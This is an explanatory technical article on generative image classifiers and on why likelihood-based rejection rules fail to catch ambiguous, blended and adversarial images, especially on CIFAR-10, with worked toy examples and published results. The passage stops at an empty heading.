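# Limits of generative classifiers in rejecting ambiguous and adversarial inputs

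## What is a generative classifier, and why was it expected to refuse what it cannot classify?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate only p(y|x), the probability of class y given the input x. A generative classifier instead models p(x|y) for each class, which measures how probable a given image is among images of that class, and picks the class that makes the image most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) traces the idea back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. Later methods included naive Bayes, which treats every pixel as independent of the others once the class is fixed. That assumption works very poorly for photographs, and the generative approach fell out of favour until deep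 generative models, the kind of network that now produces images and text, supplied a far better p(x|y).

Generative classifiers attracted renewed interest partly because they were expected to refuse inputs they could not classify, a benefit largely separate from accuracy. A model of what cats and dogs look like should give a photograph of an aeroplane a low score under both classes, and the classifier could then decline to answer. The same reasoning seemed to apply to an image halfway between a cat and a dog, and to an image altered to force a wrong label. On handwritten digits, these classifiers often do refuse the inputs they should, but on small colour photographs the best-studied ones accept a blend of two pictures as readily as a real one.

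### From likelihood to label

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x|y) is the class-conditional likelihood, p(y) is the prior (how common the class is), and p(x) is the marginal likelihood, which is the average of p(x|y) over all classes, weighted by their priors. The result, p(y|x), is the posterior. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, point out that this is the same softmax calculation that ends an ordinary neural classifier. The scores that go into the softmax, called logits, have no fixed meaning in a discriminative network, but in a generative classifier each one is log p(x, y), the log of the joint density of the image and the label.

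Dividing by p(x) removes the scale of the class densities from the posterior. If two equally common classes give an image densities of 0.2 and 0.1, the posterior is two thirds to one third. Densities of 0.000002 and 0.000001 give the same posterior, though the image is a hundred thousand times less likely under either class. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) argues that generative classifiers have an advantage here because a posterior always sums to one, so an even split may mean that the image fits both classes or neither, and only the likelihoods distinguish the two cases.

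A discriminative network has no such second reading. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently call a dog a truck, because the features that separate the two vehicles happen to match something about the dog and its training did not require it to learn others. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs from its internal features. The AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random foreign input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

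### Measuring how likely an image is

For continuous data p(x|y) is a density and not a probability. It can exceed 1, and it yields a probability only when one adds it up over a region. An image also has thousands of pixel values, so the raw numbers are unmanageable, and researchers report bits per dimension instead:

bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (number of pixel values × log 2)

A lower score in bits per dimension means that an image is more likely under the model. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks. Each image is 32 pixels square with three colour channels, so it has 3,072 values. A score of 3.5 bits per dimension therefore comes to about 10,750 bits for the whole image, roughly the length of the file that an ideal compressor built on the model would produce.

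Several kinds of network can supply the density. The normalizing flow is the most convenient for analysis, because it gives the exact figure. A flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a point z = f(x) in a "latent" space of the same size, where the data should follow a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

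log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes volume around that point. A common design stacks many simple layers so that the determinant is easy to compute. Each layer splits its input in two, passes one half through unchanged, and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for the other. Undoing a layer takes a subtraction and a division, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logs of the scales.

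Turning a flow into a classifier takes one change. In place of a single Gaussian in latent space, Mackowiak and colleagues give each class its own, with unit variance and a centre μ(y):

log p(x|y) = log N(f(x); μ(y), 1) + log |det J(x)|

The determinant does not depend on y, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. With equal priors, the classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest to f(x). But the determinant remains in p(x|y) and p(x), so a likelihood threshold depends on a term that does not affect the label.

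### Three rules for refusing

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed three rejection rules for such a classifier. Each rule computes a score for every training example and refuses a new input if its score is more than α standard deviations above the training mean. A smaller α makes the rule stricter. In their attack experiments, they chose thresholds that refuse 5% of clean training images.

| Rule | Score for an input x with predicted class c | Mean and standard deviation taken over | Meant to catch |
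|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −log p(x) | all training images | inputs that fit no class |
| Logit | −log p(x, c) | training images of class c | inputs that do not fit the class they received |
| Divergence | distance between the posterior for x and the average posterior for class c | training images of class c | inputs that fit two classes, or whose posterior is otherwise unusual |

The marginal and logit rules use densities that the classifier has already computed, so they need no extra model. The divergence rule uses only the posterior, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its distance, and would work equally well on a discriminative network. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma illustrated the difference on a toy problem in which the two classes form overlapping rings in the plane. The density rules refused points far from the rings. The divergence rule, with total variation as its distance,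 refused points near where the rings cross, which lie within the data but do not clearly belong to either class.

### Two classes on a line

A one-dimensional example shows when these rules agree and when they fail together. It has two equally common classes, each a Gaussian with unit variance, with means at −5 and +5. At the midpoint both classes have a density of about 0.0000015, so the posterior is 0.5 for each. The marginal density at either centre is about 0.2, roughly 134,000 times higher than at the midpoint. For ordinary data from this model, −log p(x) averages 2.11 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The midpoint scores 13.4, sixteen standard deviations above the mean, so any sensible marginal rule refuses it. The divergence rule also refuses it, because nearly every training point has a posterior close to 1 for its own class.

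If the means move to −0.5 and +0.5, so that they are 1 apart, the posterior at the midpoint is still 0.5. But the marginal density there is now 0.352, against 0.320 at either centre, because the two bell curves overlap. The midpoint is now the densest point, so any minimum density that rejects it also rejects every other input. The logit rule also fails to reject it, because −log p(x, c) is 1.74 at the midpoint, below the class average of 2.11. The divergence rule fails too, because the average posterior for a class is only about 0.60 to 0.40, so an even split is not unusual.

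In both cases, the class-conditional density falls from a class centre to the midpoint. With means a distance d apart, log p(x|y) drops by d²/8, which is 12.5 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. The second drop is too small to distinguish from the ordinary scatter of the data.

In one dimension, the second classifier is useless anyway, because even the best possible classifier gets only 69% of cases correct when the means are 1 apart. The marginal density dips between the classes only when the means are more than 2 apart, and at a separation of 2 the best possible accuracy is 84%. So in one dimension, a classifier accurate enough to use has a low-density region between its classes, and much of the optimism about images comes from assuming that the same holds in 3,072 dimensions.

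### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier err. Two measures of the size of the change are standard. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. A common L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 lets every value change by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can barely see the difference. An image with every value changed by the full 0.031 is at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the original.

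In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can therefore calculate which small change to each pixel most increases the classifier's error. The term is ambiguous when the defence includes a rejection rule. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma use it in their main experiments for an attacker who can differentiate through the classifier but does not know that a detector exists. An adaptive attack targets the whole defence, including the rejection rule, and looks for an image that is both misclassified and accepted. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) insist on testing against adaptive attacks, because evaluations that do not attack the detector have produced greatly exaggerated claims of robustness.

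### Grounds for hope

The most general argument is that a generative model has to account for the entire input, while a discriminative network may ignore everything in an image that does not help to separate the classes. An attacker can exploit any shortcut the discriminative network has learned. A flow, being invertible, cannot lose any information about the input. Fetaya and colleagues give this as a reason to expect such a model to be harder to fool. Li, Kumar and Pathak have since found a benefit of the kind the argument predicts. On a benchmark of tissue slides, where the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, their generative classifier reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for the best discriminative baseline. This is evidence of more accurate labeling under changed conditions, but it does not show whether the classifier would refuse an input it cannot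 label.

A more specific hope came from the off-manifold conjecture. Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. This part, called the data manifold, can be pictured as a thin curved sheet. The conjecture is that adversarial changes push an image off the sheet. A good density model would then assign the altered image a low likelihood, even if the misled classifier were confident.

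The main early evidence came from Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*. They trained a PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel value at a time, on clean CIFAR-10 images, and attacked an ordinary classifier with several standard methods under the budget of 8 out of 255. The PixelCNN typically gave the attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood but harmed accuracy far less, so a low likelihood indicates a disturbed image, not specifically an attack. The attackers also had no reason to keep the likelihood high.

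Song and colleagues then built a defence that shifts each image towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the defence and the classifier as one system. At an L∞ distance of 0.031, accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% reported for the defence with a plain network. The usual reason for demanding adaptive attacks is that a defence can look strong merely because nobody has designed an attack against it.

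*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) challenged the conjecture itself. It describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere, and so never left the data manifold, still found errors. On the inner sphere, these were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

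Two replies gave reasons to remain hopeful. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that if a model has the right symmetries of the data built in (for the spheres, indifference to rotation), adversarial examples can exist only where the data density is low. This condition is hard to meet for photographs, whose symmetries are difficult to specify. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma argued that a separate density model may represent the data quite differently from the classifier it guards, and so may miss errors that lie on the manifold. A generative classifier uses the same model for both jobs. Their argument depends on this model approximating the true distribution accurately. If it does, the logit rule accepts an image only when the image lies close to the manifold of its assigned class. That label should then be correct unless the image is ambiguous,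 and the divergence rule is meant to catch ambiguous images. Their own tests, on digits and a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, largely supported the idea.

### The house-number problem

The idea that a system should refuse low-density inputs goes back at least to Christopher Bishop in 1994, but there was already reason for caution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea on modern networks in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). A flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs it had never seen. Lower scores mean higher likelihood, so the flow rated the SVHN images as more likely, by about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model, autoregressive models and variational autoencoders, did the same, and the flow gave its lowest score, 0.589, to images of a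 single flat colour. The effect persists. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) cite AUROC values below 10% for this pair of datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to simple pixel statistics. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and less variance, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, near its middle. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists competing explanations, including that in high dimensions a region of high density can hold almost none of the probability, just as the single most likely sequence of tosses of a biased coin hardly ever occurs. Li, Lu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that p(x) alone is not enough to tell whether x comes from another source, because that depends on how p(x) compares with the density of x under that source.

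Researchers nonetheless had a reason to think that generative classifiers might avoid this problem. Nalisnick's test examines whether a model without classes can recognise any foreign dataset. Refusing ambiguous and adversarial inputs looks like a narrower task, because the boundary that matters lies between classes the model has learned to separate. Fetaya and colleagues observe that p(x|y) has to decrease towards the decision boundary if the classifier is to work at all. If an attacker alters an image of a dog so that it is classified as a cat, the model should therefore give it a low likelihood as a cat, even if it gives a house number a high likelihood as a CIFAR-10 image. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma knew of the house-number result and suggested a second threshold to refuse inputs with suspiciously high likelihood as well, but left it for later work.

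*Generative Robust Classification* (2022) states that p(x|y) must be low on both ordinary foreign inputs and adversarial ones, which existing density models did not achieve. The boundary argument does not guarantee this either, because it shows which way p(x|y) changes but not by how much. When the means are 1 apart, the density of a class also falls towards the boundary, from 0.399 to 0.352, but all three rules accept the midpoint. The log-likelihood of a photograph runs to thousands of units, and a difference of a few units between two classes is enough for a confident label.

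## How much of an image's likelihood depends on its class?

p(x|y) does fall towards a class boundary, but Fetaya and colleagues argue that the fall is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between photographs. The class accounts for only a few bits of an image's likelihood, so learning it improves the maximum-likelihood training objective only slightly.

### Splitting the training loss

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters θ of a model so that the average of −log pθ(x, y), taken over real images and their labels, becomes as small as possible. The joint density factorises as pθ(x) pθ(y|x), so the average splits into two parts:

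E[−log pθ(x, y)] = E[−log pθ(x)] + E[−log pθ(y|x)]

The image term, on the left of the sum, measures how well the model predicts images without using their class labels. The label term measures how well the model predicts the class from the image. It is the cross-entropy loss, the only term that an ordinary discriminative network minimises.

If a model has learned nothing about the classes and gives each of C equally common classes a posterior of 1/C, its label term is log C. A perfect classifier gives every image's true label a probability of 1, so its label term is zero. Learning the classes perfectly therefore lowers the loss by log C, or by less if some images are truly ambiguous. Some models are trained on −log pθ(x|y) instead, but with equal priors that loss differs from the joint one only by the constant log C, so the same argument applies.

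A similar ceiling applies to each image separately. The marginal likelihood p(x) is the average of the C class densities, and none of them is negative, so p(x) is at least p(x|y)/C. Taking logs gives

log p(x|y) − log p(x) ≤ log C

for every image and every label. Nothing limits the difference in the other direction. A model may give an image an arbitrarily low density under some class, and if that class is the true one, the loss has no upper bound. Fetaya and colleagues point out that this makes matters worse. Ignoring the label costs log C, while a confident mistake can cost any amount, so a model that cannot separate the classes reliably scores better by keeping them close together.

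### Ten thousand bits against three

For ten classes, log C is 3.32 bits. The best CIFAR-10 flow that Fetaya and colleagues trained scored 3.53 bits per dimension, or about 10,800 bits per image over 3,072 values. The gap is larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and so a log C of about 10 bits. Without any label term, the flow that Mackowiak and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels square reached 2.59 bits per dimension, or about 390,000 bits per image over 150,528 values.

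| Images | Classes | Values per image | Bits per dimension | Bits per image | Most the label can be worth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, padded to 32 × 32 | 10 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 1,024 | 3.32 bits | 0.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,072 | 3.53 | 10,844 | 3.32 bits | 0.03% |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 150,528 | 2.59 | 389,868 | 9.97 bits | 0.003% |

A CIFAR-10 label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, or about 0.001 bits per dimension. Researchers usually report likelihoods to two decimal places, and a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits per image, nine times the information in the label. Two models could therefore have the same published likelihood even if one fully captures the differences between classes and the other ignores them.

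van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, had noticed the disproportion earlier. They gave a PixelCNN the ImageNet label of each training picture and calculated that, at 32 pixels square, this supplied only about 0.003 bits per value. They saw no big change in likelihood. The generated pictures, however, looked much better, with clearly distinct animals and objects for each class.

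The figures can also be read as file sizes. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that a model's negative log-likelihood in bits is the average length of the file that a lossless compressor built on the model would produce. If a sender and a receiver share such a model, already knowing that an image is of a horse saves them at most log C bits, because otherwise the sender could transmit the label in log C bits and then use the code for horses. With ten classes, that is 3.32 bits. A person looking at the picture cares most about those bits, but in the file they count the same as any other 3.32 bits, such as those for the exact brightness of a patch of grass.

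### An older form of the argument

A model can have an excellent likelihood and still generate almost nothing but noise. Theis and colleagues make this related point, which they credit to an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre. Mixing an excellent image model p with a useless one q, such as white noise, in the proportion 0.01p + 0.99q gives a model whose samples are noise 99% of the time. But the mixture's density at any image x is at least 0.01p(x), so its log-likelihood is lower than that of p by at most log 100, which is 4.61 nats (natural-log units), or 6.6 bits. This difference is small, since the log-likelihoods of competing CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands.

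Theis and colleagues did not conclude that such a model would classify badly. Given an image x, the mixture's posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors of p and q, and the weight on p is

α = σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a real photograph, p(x) exceeds q(x) by such a factor that subtracting ln 99 = 4.6 makes no difference, and α is practically 1. The useless component dominates the samples and has no influence on the labels. Fetaya and colleagues in effect leave the image part of the model alone and damage the label part. Replacing p(y|x) by a uniform guess costs log C and leaves a classifier that performs at chance. In both cases the cost stays fixed while the log-likelihood grows with the number of pixels.

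The insensitivity also depends on the direction of the divergence between the model and the data. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Pθ), which is the average of log(P/Pθ) over real data. This penalises a model heavily for missing real images and lightly for placing density where no images occur. Theis and colleagues show this by fitting a single Gaussian to data from several clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit covers all the clusters and much of the empty space around them, whereas minimising either of two other measures of distance gives a Gaussian that fits one cluster well and misses the rest.

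The paper by Fetaya and colleagues is inconsistent about which divergence maximum likelihood minimises. Its discussion of adversarial examples gives the reverse divergence, KL(Pθ‖P), while its later discussion of outliers correctly gives KL(P‖Pθ). The difference matters for rejecting inputs because the reverse divergence averages over the model's own samples and so would penalise density in regions without data, which is the penalty a rejecting classifier needs. The error doesn't affect the paper's theoretical counterexample, which keeps both divergences small.

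### What the models learned

If the label contributes so little to the likelihood, models with and without class labels should have about the same likelihood, and they do. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and reported 2.92 bits per dimension without labels and 2.94 with them. They attributed the slightly worse result with labels to overfitting, which the labels made harder to avoid. The labels could have improved the result by at most about 0.001 bits per dimension.

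*Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray, 2017) compares eight kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 with and without labels. Labels improved six and worsened two. The best flow rose from 3,049 nats to 3,058, and another fell from 2,568 to 2,475. These changes are weak evidence of a label's value, because a label carries only 2.3 nats of information and most of the figures have error bars more than 20 nats wide. The paper also averages over the ten classes at test time, so even the conditional models did not receive the image's label. The differences must come from how well each network fitted the pixels.

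Ignoring the class hurts a model's accuracy far more than its likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues trained a flow with one Gaussian per class in latent space and a variant of PixelCNN++, first by maximum likelihood and then with changes that give the label extra weight.

| Model and data | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Extra bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, MNIST | plain | 96.9% | 0.95 | – |
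| Flow, MNIST | best variant | 99.3% | 1.00 | 51 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | plain | 56.8% | 3.47 | – |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | label term reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 | 215 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | best variant | 84.0% | 3.53 | 184 |
| PixelCNN++ variant, CIFAR-10 | plain | 25.48% | 3.05 | – |
| PixelCNN++ variant, CIFAR-10 | label term reweighted | 85.78% | 3.34 | 891 |

The best variant of the flow reserves a small part of the latent space for the class. The flow's likelihoods are comparable with each other but not exactly comparable with those in other papers, because Fetaya and colleagues padded the images with extra channels of noise.

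In the PixelCNN++ experiment, accuracy rose by 60 percentage points, but likelihood fell by about 890 bits per image. Better classification can raise likelihood by at most 3.3 bits per image, so the loss was roughly 270 times the largest possible gain. Judged by likelihood alone, the less accurate version, which mislabels three in four images, is a much better model.

The 25.48% figure probably exaggerates how badly plain training does. Fetaya and colleagues replaced PixelCNN++'s usual mixture of ten components per pixel with one component per class, which restricts how the network can use the label. Their plain variant also had a worse likelihood than the class-conditional model of Salimans and colleagues (3.05 against 2.94). In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied Bayes' rule to an ordinary class-conditional PixelCNN, in which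 the label influences every layer, and reached 60.05% on CIFAR-10. That is close to the plain flow's 56.8% and far below the 92.58% of a standard discriminative network in the same study.

Ravuri and Vinyals also trained a standard network only on images the PixelCNN generated and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy was 64.02%, only slightly better than applying Bayes' rule to the PixelCNN. So the weakness seems to lie in what the PixelCNN had learned about the classes, and another way of getting labels from it would not have helped much.

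### An image with the wrong label

Even a flow that ranks classes well enough to classify images fairly accurately assigns an image nearly the same likelihood with a wrong label as with the correct one.

To see why, one can ask how large a lead the right class needs for a confident prediction. Suppose every other class trails it by at least m in log-likelihood. Then the C − 1 rivals together carry at most (C − 1)e^(−m) times its weight. For the right class to have a posterior of at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough that

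m = log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

which is slightly more than necessary, since C − 1 would do in place of C. Fetaya and colleagues put in ten classes and δ = 0.00001, a confidence of 99.999%, and give the answer as "about 6". That is the sum in base-10 logarithms, 1 + 5. In nats, the unit that the formula needs if m is a difference of natural logs, it is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8, or 19.9 bits. The corrected lead is more than twice as large, but the conclusion stands, because the whole image comes to about 7,500 nats.

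A likelihood threshold can easily miss a loss of 20 bits because likelihood varies much more than that between real images. Fetaya and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 detection threshold at 4.0 bits per dimension, and 21.4% of genuine test images scored worse than that. An image at the threshold is about 1,400 bits less likely than one at the flow's average. For a wrong label alone to push an average image past the threshold, the model would have to consider the wrong class less probable than the right one by a factor of about 10^435. That much certainty would be unjustified, since the model misclassifies one test image in six.

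For every test image, Fetaya and colleagues computed the likelihood under the correct class and under the most probable wrong class, and plotted histograms of both. The difference between the two likelihoods was much smaller than the variation from image to image. A detector would have to accept a horse photograph labeled "deer" along with the same photograph labeled "horse".

A flow-based classifier can be accurate even when the gap between class likelihoods is this small. Suppose two classes are unit-variance Gaussians in latent space, with centres a distance d apart. An image's log-likelihood is on average d²/2 nats higher under its own class than under the other, so a gap of 13.8 nats needs a separation of only 5.3. At that separation, the classifier would mislabel fewer than one image in 200. In one dimension, the marginal density at the midpoint is about a sixteenth of the density at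 either centre, and a marginal rule would score the midpoint about three standard deviations above the average.

In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point lies about 55 units from the centre of its own class, ten times the distance between the centres. Even under a perfect flow, log-density varies between images with a standard deviation of 39 nats, because each of the many coordinates adds a little randomness. The classes are as easy to tell apart as they were in one dimension, since the distance between their centres has not changed. But the lead of 13.8 nats is now only about a third of a standard deviation, and the dip between the classes, under 3 nats, is too small to notice against this variation. The log-densities of real photographs under a real flow vary even more.

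The logit rule of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma scores an image by −log p(x, c), where c is the predicted class. This equals the marginal score, −log p(x), plus −log p(c|x). The predicted class has the highest posterior, so p(c|x) is at least 1/C and −log p(c|x) lies between 0 and log C. On CIFAR-10, the two scores of an image therefore differ by at most 3.32 bits. In practice the logit rule is the marginal rule with a separate threshold for each class, and it has little power to detect a dog that the classifier has labelled a cat.

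In principle, a model could give an unambiguous image of a horse a vanishingly small density as a deer, as the true distribution would. But training provides almost no incentive to do so. Once the right class has a posterior of 0.99999, the label term of the loss for that image is 0.00001 nats, so making the wrong class even less likely can improve the loss by no more than that.

### Is the trade-off a law?

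Fetaya and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds". The limit of log C on how much the label can contribute to the likelihood is a theorem that holds for any model, but the trade-off between likelihood and accuracy is not. The true distribution of images and labels minimises both the image term and the label term of the loss, so a model that matched it would have the best possible likelihood and accuracy. A model's excess loss over the true distribution is the sum of its excess on the image and its excess on the label, and neither can be negative. A model whose loss is within a small fraction of a bit of the true distribution's would therefore have to classify almost as well as possible.

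Existing models are nowhere near that close. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) lists 2.49 bits per dimension as the best CIFAR-10 likelihood at the time. The plain flow's 3.47 is about 3,000 bits per image worse, so the flow could gain thousands of bits by predicting pixels better but at most 3.3 by predicting labels better. In that position, a network of limited size can easily improve its likelihood while its accuracy stays poor or declines.

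Several results show a trade-off between modelling images well and classifying them accurately. On ImageNet, even the smallest weight on the label that Mackowiak and colleagues tried raised the score from 2.59 to 4.34 bits per dimension, or about 263,000 extra bits per image, for an accuracy of 67.3%. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, found a trade-off without changing the training objective. They tested visual autoregressive (VAR) models, which turn an image into discrete tokens and predict them from coarse to fine, on 100 ImageNet classes. From the smallest of four models to the largest, the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, improved from 12.00 to 5.26, while accuracy fell from 83.30% to 64.96%. The larger models predicted the tokens better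 under the right label, but also under a wrong one, so the label contributed less to the total likelihood.

Newer work suggests that the answer depends on the model's design. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, compared models of two sizes on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Models that read the tokens in a fixed order became worse classifiers as they grew: accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.0% for a VAR model and from 64.0% to 55.9% for LlamaGen, which reads an image row by row. An autoregressive model that can take the tokens in any order improved from 78.0% to 81.3% when its log-likelihoods were averaged over 20 random orders. In this model, individual tokens were most informative about the class after about 70 of the 256 tokens, and became less informative later. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that late tokens are easy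 to predict from their neighbours, so the label helps little in predicting them.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, provide similar evidence. Li, Kumar and Pathak tracked a diffusion classifier as it learned to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, and its accuracy rose as its generative loss on held-out images fell. On a second dataset, of birds against different backgrounds, both began to get worse when the model overfitted. This compares stages in the training of a single model, so it does not rule out a trade-off between models of different sizes, but it is hard to reconcile with a general conflict between modelling images well and classifying them well.

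The clearest counterexample to a trade-off between accuracy and likelihood is the score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues, which reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, better on both measures than the flows of Fetaya and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison with earlier work makes the old trade-off look somewhat more regular than it was, because it lists an ImageNet result from Mackowiak and colleagues, 67.3% at 4.34 bits per dimension, as a CIFAR-10 result. But a single model with both high accuracy and good likelihood is enough to show that the two are compatible.

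The score that classifies best may not be the best estimate of the likelihood. Sudakov and colleagues combined the likelihoods from 20 token orders in two ways, taking either the log of their average or the average of their logs. The average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average, so it is the looser estimate of log p(x|y), but it gave 81.3% accuracy against 76.0% for the tighter one. They attribute the difference to training, which had optimised the average of the logs.

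## What likelihood do blends of two images get?

Fetaya and colleagues tested whether generative models give a low density to blends of two images, such as a horse and a truck. The models did so for handwritten digits but failed completely for CIFAR-10. A good model should give these blends a low density because nothing like them appears in the training data, so they ought to be easier to catch than real photographs with the wrong label.

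### From one image to another

They took two real images, x₀ and x₁, from different classes and mixed them pixel by pixel:

x(α) = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

Each blend combines two images that the flow classified correctly and accepted under its likelihood threshold. The blends lie on a straight line between the two images, with the first at α = 0 and the second at α = 1. At α = 0.5 both show through equally, as in a double exposure. The flow then scored images along this line.

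| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images | 1,487 | 1,179 |
| Threshold (bits per dimension) | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Real test images the threshold refuses | none | 21.4% |
| Average likelihood between the endpoints | falls | rises slightly |
| Blends | whole line accepted for 0.5% of pairs | all accepted |

The MNIST threshold accepts every real test digit, yet it rejected at least one of 100 sampled blends for all but about seven pairs. It may have accepted other blends of those pairs, since an image with 2% of another digit mixed in still looks like a digit. The CIFAR-10 threshold rejects a fifth of real photographs but rejected none of the blends. On average, the blends had slightly higher likelihoods than the photographs they were made from, even though those photographs came only from the most likely 78.6%. MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds behaved like CIFAR-10.

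Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 flow "mashes" the classes together, so that one can move from one class's Gaussian to another's without crossing a region of low likelihood. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, offer a related explanation for flows in general. A flow applies a continuous transformation to a connected distribution, so it cannot easily represent separate clusters and puts spurious density on the connections between them. Both explanations assume that the model has filled the gap between the classes, but a blend can have a high likelihood even when the gap is intact.

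### Why averaging can raise likelihood

Suppose again that the two classes are unit-variance Gaussians in a D-dimensional latent space, with centres a distance s apart, and that the flow is linear. The midpoint of two images in pixel space then maps to the midpoint of their latent points, and the determinant term is the same for every image. An image's log-likelihood under a class therefore varies only with the squared distance from its latent point to the class centre, and falls by half a nat for each unit increase in squared distance.

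A real image differs from its class centre by random detail with a variance of 1 in every coordinate, so its squared distance from the centre averages D. In the midpoint of two images, the two sets of random detail partly cancel, which halves their variance and leaves D/2. The midpoint is also displaced by s/2 towards the other class, which adds s²/4. On average, therefore,

log p(midpoint | y) − log p(real image | y) = D/4 − s²/8

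The first term is the gain from cancelled detail, and the second is the loss from leaving the class. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072 and the gain is 768 nats. At s = 8, a classifier separates the two classes with 99.997% accuracy, but the loss is only 8 nats. The midpoint's log-likelihood is therefore 760 nats (about 1,100 bits) higher than a real image's, even though the classes are distinct and the model is exactly right about both. The gain and loss are equal at s = √(2D), about 78, where a classifier's error rate would be about 10^−335.

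Real images lie on a thin shell about 55 units from their class centre. The midpoint of two points on a shell lies inside it, here about 39 units from either centre, where the density is higher. Blending two images of the same class would raise the likelihood by almost the same amount, 768 nats. Same-class blends could therefore help tell the explanations apart, because two horses should gain about as much as a horse and a truck if the rise comes from cancelled detail, but Fetaya and colleagues blended only images from different classes.

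The calculation assumes that real images follow the model exactly, that their latent coordinates are independent, and that the flow is linear. None of these assumptions holds for a real flow on photographs. A real flow is nonlinear, so it can map the midpoint of two images far from the midpoint of their latent points, and its Jacobian determinant varies from image to image. The toy model shows that likelihood can be high between classes without a bridge of density. It does not predict the size of the effect, and the rise that Fetaya and colleagues observed was small.

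Whether a blend gets a higher or lower likelihood than the original images may depend on the images. Suppose a model adapts to how rough each region of a picture is, so that a pixel value in a region whose random detail has standard deviation σ takes log₂ σ bits plus a constant to encode, with fewer bits meaning higher likelihood. Averaging two equally rough regions divides σ by √2 and saves half a bit per value. But if one region is smooth sky and the other is grass ten times as rough, the blend keeps the grass texture at half strength, and each value takes 0.67 bits more than the average for the two originals. The two effects balance when one region is about 3.7 times as rough as the other. Photographs contain both kinds of pair, so a flexible model could give blends either a higher or a lower likelihood overall.

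### Would a second threshold help?

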